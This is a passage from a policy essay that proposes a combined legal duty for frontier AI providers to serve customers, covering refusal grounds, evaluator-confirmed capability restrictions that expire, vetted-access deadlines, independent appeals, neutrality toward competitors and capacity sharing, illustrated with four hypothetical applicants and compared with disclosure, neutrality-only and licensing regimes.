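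Most clauses of a combined rule have a clear model in older law. The last one in the table doesn't.

| Clause | Model in carrier or bank law | Nearest practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which providers must serve | The shelved American fair access rule, for banks with over $100 billion in assets | New York's frontier AI law, for large developers |
| Closed list of refusals | The EU basic bank account | Usage policies that let providers act on suspicion |
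| Evidence for restricting a capability | Chlorine by rail: safety agencies set the rules and the railway must carry | Providers' own tests, and a classified government threshold |
| Published criteria | Railways' published rates | Anthropic's evidence list for each tier |
| Deadlines | Ten business days for a basic account | Anthropic's targets of two days and two weeks |
| Written reasons | The EU basic account | General factors only |
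| Independent appeal | The EU's out-of-court bodies | Appeals to the provider's own staff |
| Equal treatment of competitors | The Interstate Commerce Act, and section 202 of the Communications Act | None; Anthropic cut off Windsurf |
| Sharing scarce capacity | The coal-wagon rules of 1920 | Providers decide |
| Limits on identity data | American telephone rules, which check bulk callers hardest | Photo ID and data retention for vetted users |
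| Protection from liability | Protection for banks that report suspicious customers | None |
| Restrictions that lapse | No close match; India's small accounts expire unless the customer supplies more proof | Anthropic widened access to Mythos when it chose to |

### Who must serve, and whom may they refuse?

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. That approach suits a duty to serve, because customers deal with a company whose models change every few months. The AI AGENT Act counts customers, which would cover ChatGPT but could miss a provider that sells mostly to businesses, so revenue is a better measure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according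 to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The combined rule could use the same figure for companies that sell a frontier model to the public. Cloud resellers would need the same duty, because otherwise a customer with a right to access from Anthropic could still lose its account at Amazon.

A company could avoid the rule by keeping its best model for its own use. Common carrier law wouldn't prevent this, because a carrier owed the public only the service it offered. Forcing a company to sell a model it thinks is too dangerous would be a much bigger step.

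A provider could refuse or close an ordinary account on five grounds. The customer hasn't paid, or the law forbids serving them. The customer has deliberately used the model for serious wrongdoing, or has used false details or a web of accounts to get round a limit or an earlier ban. Or the provider has no capacity to spare. "Deliberately" comes from Europe's rules on closing basic bank accounts. A provider that merely suspects misuse could suspend the account for ten business days while it checks, which gives it time to read the logs. (All the time limits here are illustrative.)

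Such a rule would change current practice. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three reasons for banning an account: repeated violations of its usage policy, sign-up from an unsupported location, and violations of its terms of service. The last is broad enough to cover almost anything, so Anthropic would have to specify which terms justify a ban. It could still choose the countries where it sells. But within those countries it couldn't refuse a customer an ordinary account for being majority-owned by a Chinese group, unless Congress added that ground, as Ramzanali and Rajan's draft does.

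### What would put a capability behind vetting?

A provider could restrict a capability on the day it discovered a danger. It would then send its evidence to an independent evaluator, naturally CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The restriction would end unless the evaluator confirmed it in a written finding within 60 days. The evaluator could also order a restriction that a provider had failed to impose, so that the rule covered reckless companies as well as overcautious ones.

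The finding would have to show that the model gives an attacker substantially more help in causing serious harm than models anyone can already buy or download, and that filters can't block that help without blocking a lot of ordinary work. Toh and Jain similarly define their top tier mainly by tests of dangerous abilities, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and use the computing power used in training only as a rough floor. Where a system's safety is unproven, they would let the regulator place it one tier higher until the developer supplies evidence. The combined rule would allow that for 60 days.

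The US government already has part of what such a rule would need. President Trump's June order disclaims any licensing requirement, but according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, it sets up a benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that this threshold is classified. Some secrecy makes sense, because developers could train their models to pass a published test. Applicants can do without the test questions, but they need to know which capability is restricted, roughly why, and until when. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, likewise begins its advice to governments of countries that produce frontier models by recommending that they publish the criteria and the process.

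Each finding would expire after six months unless the evaluator renewed it based on new evidence. In cybersecurity, closed models are roughly six months ahead of downloadable ones, so renewal would usually depend on whether attackers could now get the same help elsewhere. If they could, that level of help would return to general access, while the stronger abilities of newer models would still require vetting. A restriction on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would have come up for renewal in October.

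CAISI couldn't do this work on its present budget, which Third Way puts at $15 million. Third Way thinks CAISI needs at least $100 million a year.

### What would an applicant for vetted access get?

Anthropic already publishes the documents it wants from each kind of applicant, but submitting them doesn't guarantee approval. Under the combined rule, a provider would have to approve any applicant who submitted the required documents, unless it had specific evidence against that applicant.

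A provider would have ten business days to decide on an application for a defensive tier and thirty for an offensive one. Approval shouldn't be automatic when a provider misses the deadline, since an attacker could then get in by applying during a busy month. The applicant could instead appeal, and would meanwhile get any lower tier it qualified for. Anthropic already gives this interim access while it reviews applications for its higher tiers.

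The provider would give a refused applicant the specific reason in writing. If the reason would show an attacker how he was detected, the provider would send it to the appeal body instead. No AI Lockout, a new student-led campaign, wants similar protections for people whose accounts are banned, including clear reasons, human review and a way to regain access.

Currently, a banned customer appeals to the company that banned them. Anthropic's appeal form works only for someone logged in to the banned account, and the company warns that replies are taking longer than normal. Under OpenAI's terms, as quoted by the tracking site ConductAtlas, appeals go to OpenAI's support team.

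Internal review can wrongly ban a customer or wrongly reinstate one. Gadget Review's *A Judge Cut One Man Off From ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit about a user whom OpenAI's safety system flagged in August 2025 for activity involving "mass casualty weapons". According to the article, OpenAI upheld his ban on appeal, then reversed its decision the next day and apologised. He then generated fake psychological reports about a woman, with invented scores, and distributed them. An outside reviewer with the whole file and several days to read it might have decided better. But any appeals process will sometimes reopen an account that should have stayed closed, so a customer banned for dangerous conduct should stay banned until the appeal is over.

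For general access, a provider could ask for contact and payment details but not for government ID. OpenAI would have to stop requiring ID checks for some advanced models on general sale, unless the evaluator had found that those models had a restricted capability. Customers with very high usage would have to identify their business and its owners, much as American telephone companies must check bulk callers more closely.

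Vetted applicants would still show their documents, but the provider would keep only the result of the check. Bank law is a poor model here because it generally requires banks to keep identity records for at least five years. The provider could keep vetted users' conversations for 30 days, Anthropic's default for its Mythos models, and use them only to look for misuse.

### Competitors, shortages and lawsuits

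The rule could adopt Ramzanali and Rajan's ban on unjust discrimination with few changes, once its security exception is fixed. American antitrust law is unlikely to deal with a provider that degrades or denies service to its rivals, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). Ramzanali and Rajan don't settle how the ban would be enforced, but they mention federal agencies, state attorneys general and private lawsuits. Private lawsuits matter most to a customer like Windsurf, which had five days' notice and couldn't have waited for an agency to open an investigation.

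Providers also run short of computing power. Earlier in 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. Transformer, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials seemed worried partly about misuse and partly that Anthropic couldn't serve both more customers and the government. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) objects in principle to leaving access to AI output solely to the market. Letting the White House decide who gets access is hardly better, at least without published rules.

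The old coal-wagon rule, under which everyone takes the same percentage cut when capacity runs short, is a workable start. Suppose a provider can handle 100 units of requests an hour, but its own coding tool sends 60 and its outside customers send 80. Under the rule, each gets about 71 per cent of what it requested, so the tool gets about 43 units and the outside customers 57. If the provider served its own tool first, the outside customers would get 40, half of what they requested.

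During a shortage, each customer's share of computing capacity would have to follow recent use, because customers who expected a shortage would otherwise inflate their requests. New customers would need a small reserve. The government could get priority only with a formal order. A provider could still cause a shortage by moving computers from serving customers to research, and a regulator would struggle to judge whether the research justified it.

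The rule would also include a safe harbour, so a provider that followed the published criteria and watched for misuse afterwards would not be liable for admitting a customer.

### Four applicants

Under this rule, a student with no passport who wants help with her coursework gets an ordinary account, because the provider isn't allowed to ask for government ID. If she can't pay, she gets whatever free plan the provider offers everyone else.

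Her case becomes harder if she has started looking for security flaws and wants a defensive tier. Anthropic accepts a passport, driving licence or national identity card, but she needs the physical document. If she has none, the rule could follow India's small accounts and give her a limited version of the tier on weaker proof, such as a letter from her university, until she obtains a document. The agency would decide whether a letter is good enough. A forged letter is much cheaper than a forged passport, and a university office may take weeks to confirm a real letter.

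A two-partner security testing firm in Nairobi breaks into clients' systems with their consent, so it needs Anthropic's Red Team tier. On the current list, the firm can show competence with one recent public credit, in its own name, for discovering a flaw. Without a credit or a similar credential, it falls under the small-firm rules, which include a year-old registration and two certified testers. Both partners must therefore hold certificates, and the firm stops qualifying if one of them leaves. The firm must also carry out background checks, which presumably means the partners check each other.

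Under the combined rule, those documents would be enough. Anthropic would have to approve the firm within thirty business days unless it had evidence against the firm. If the registration were only ten months old, Anthropic could refuse, and the partners would know to reapply in two months. They would also need separate approval for client work. Anthropic now gives that approval for services where the firm's own staff run the model and the client receives only the finished result.

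An American statute might not protect a Kenyan company at all. Congress could extend the duty to every country where a provider sells, but it would have little political reason to. Kenya could pass its own law, but a provider might then leave such a small market.

Under this rule, a start-up whose coding tool competes with the provider's own would keep its account, pay the same price as similar customers, and get the same speed. It could go to court if the provider denied it any of these. If the provider built a security product on a restricted capability, a vetted rival could use that capability on the same terms to build its own.

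The rule is much less clear about training. *LLMs should be common carriers* proposes a carrier rule under which the start-up could train a full competitor on the answers it bought. A narrower clause would let providers ban customers from training models on the answers and selling them as rivals, but not from building competing applications. If the start-up trains a small model to finish lines of code and ships it inside its tool, the tool is an application that contains a rival model, and a court could rule for either side.

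A shell company with hidden owners can get a small ordinary account, but it can't get vetted access or buy in bulk until it names the people who control it. Ordinary accounts don't require proof of ownership because asking every chat subscriber for it would shut out far more honest people than launderers.

Its owners can still get around the volume limit by opening thousands of small accounts that each stay below it, as Anthropic says its Chinese competitors did. To link those accounts, the provider needs payment, device and network data, so the privacy clause has to allow that use. Ownership is also hard to check because the Treasury has exempted American companies from reporting their real owners to the government, so a provider may have no register to compare with a customer's answer about who owns it. The provider can ban a customer for a false answer, but it will often learn that the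 answer was false only after something has gone wrong.

### Would the vetted tiers swallow the rest?

The policy writer Leicht predicts in *Cut Off* that access to frontier AI will soon be scarce and selective. If he is right, a rule that permits vetted tiers may just give the restrictions a legal basis. Every new model has abilities that look dangerous to somebody, and officials are rarely blamed for renewing an unnecessary restriction. Banks have likewise spent decades adding checks much more readily than they drop them. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that gated releases could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies, and could divert money from repairing the systems that attackers exploit.

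The six-month expiry is the main defence against a growing tier, because it makes the evaluator find new reasons for a restriction instead of making customers prove that it is pointless. Providers would also have to publish how many requests their filters block in each field, so that outsiders could see a tier growing. These measures would slow the growth but might not stop it, since an evaluator could renew restrictions by habit with a page of boilerplate each time. Even if the expiry clause worked perfectly, ordinary customers would be about half a year behind in any restricted field. That delay hardly matters to someone writing a cover letter, but it matters a good deal to our firm, because our clients' attackers may not be half a year behind.

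A second worry is that no regulator is likely to match the speed of a provider like Anthropic, which turned one tier into three within six months and built a better filter for Fable 5 in under three weeks. Under the combined rule, the provider would act first and the evaluator would check afterwards, so the provider would lose little speed. But sixty days of unreviewed restriction would have been long enough to ruin Windsurf, so a provisional restriction on a capability would have to apply to every customer at that tier, including the provider's own products, and never to a single named customer. Speed also helps only when the provider wants to act. According to *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, all three top developers have recently weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises, and no outside rule prevented it.

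The hardest objection concerns irreversible harm. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, wrongly accepting an applicant might kill a great many people, while wrongly refusing one would usually only delay a researcher. The rule should therefore not entitle people to such capabilities just because they submit the right documents. A provider could refuse if it had doubts, with no deadline for deciding, and would owe only a check that it hadn't discriminated on grounds such as race or nationality.

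This exemption is a large concession, and people would try to extend it to any capability they wanted to restrict. Congress would have to list the exempt harms itself and keep the list short, perhaps limited to weapons of mass destruction and attacks on systems such as power grids. Even that line would be hard to draw, because an attack on a hospital's computers can also kill people, and most honest security work resembles such an attack.

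### Three simpler policies

| | Student with no passport | Nairobi testers | Competing start-up | Shell company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider discretion with disclosure | Depends on the provider | Can read the criteria but can't enforce them | Can lose its account | Depends on the provider's checks |
| Neutrality rule alone | No right to an account | Must be treated like similar applicants | Protected | Mostly not covered |
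| Government licensing | No right to an account | Depends on the provider | Can lose its account | Depends on the provider's checks |
| Combined rule | Ordinary account guaranteed | Approved if its documents match, where the law covers foreigners | Protected, except over training | Small ordinary account until it names its owners |

Provider discretion with disclosure is the option closest to existing American law. California, New York and Illinois have built their frontier AI statutes around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. A legislature could also require providers to publish how many applicants they refuse, on what grounds, and how long decisions take. This would cost little, raise fewer free-speech problems than a duty to serve, and supply figures on wrongful refusals that nobody has now. But people refused access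 would get only a better explanation of the system, with no way to challenge it. ARI (2026) proposes going beyond disclosure by holding every large developer's safety framework to minimum federal standards, but its blueprint is about safe development, not customers.

A neutrality rule alone is easier to write and to defend in court than the combined rule, and it addresses the conflict of interest behind the best-documented cut-off of access so far. It could reasonably be enough for anyone worried mainly about start-ups. But it would do little for applicants whom every provider treats equally badly, such as people without documents.

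The best argument for government licensing is that it can stop a dangerous model before anybody buys it. Under the combined rule, the evaluator might reach its finding weeks after a reckless company had put the model on sale. Third Way wants a mandatory review before release, with first access for trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. The review decisions would expire, and the government could reverse them. Third Way also concedes that agencies can take years to decide on products that ship every few months, and that a White House could use the power for reasons unrelated to safety.

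Licensed private auditors might reduce both problems. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. But the AI companies would pay the auditors, and Third Way points out that neither this bill nor the related Great American AI Act requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

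Much of the criticism of licensing is about licensing without written rules. In Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that the voluntary testing programme was an involuntary approval regime from the start, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June shutdown the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact. A statute with published standards would address most of these objections. It could also make an emergency shutdown less disruptive. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends that AI companies keep serving national cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders in allied countries even when general access is curtailed.

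Licensing and the combined rule could also exist together, because a licence determines only whether a company may sell a model. Under licensing alone, the provider would still decide whether the Nairobi firm may buy the restricted version, with the same discretion it has today.
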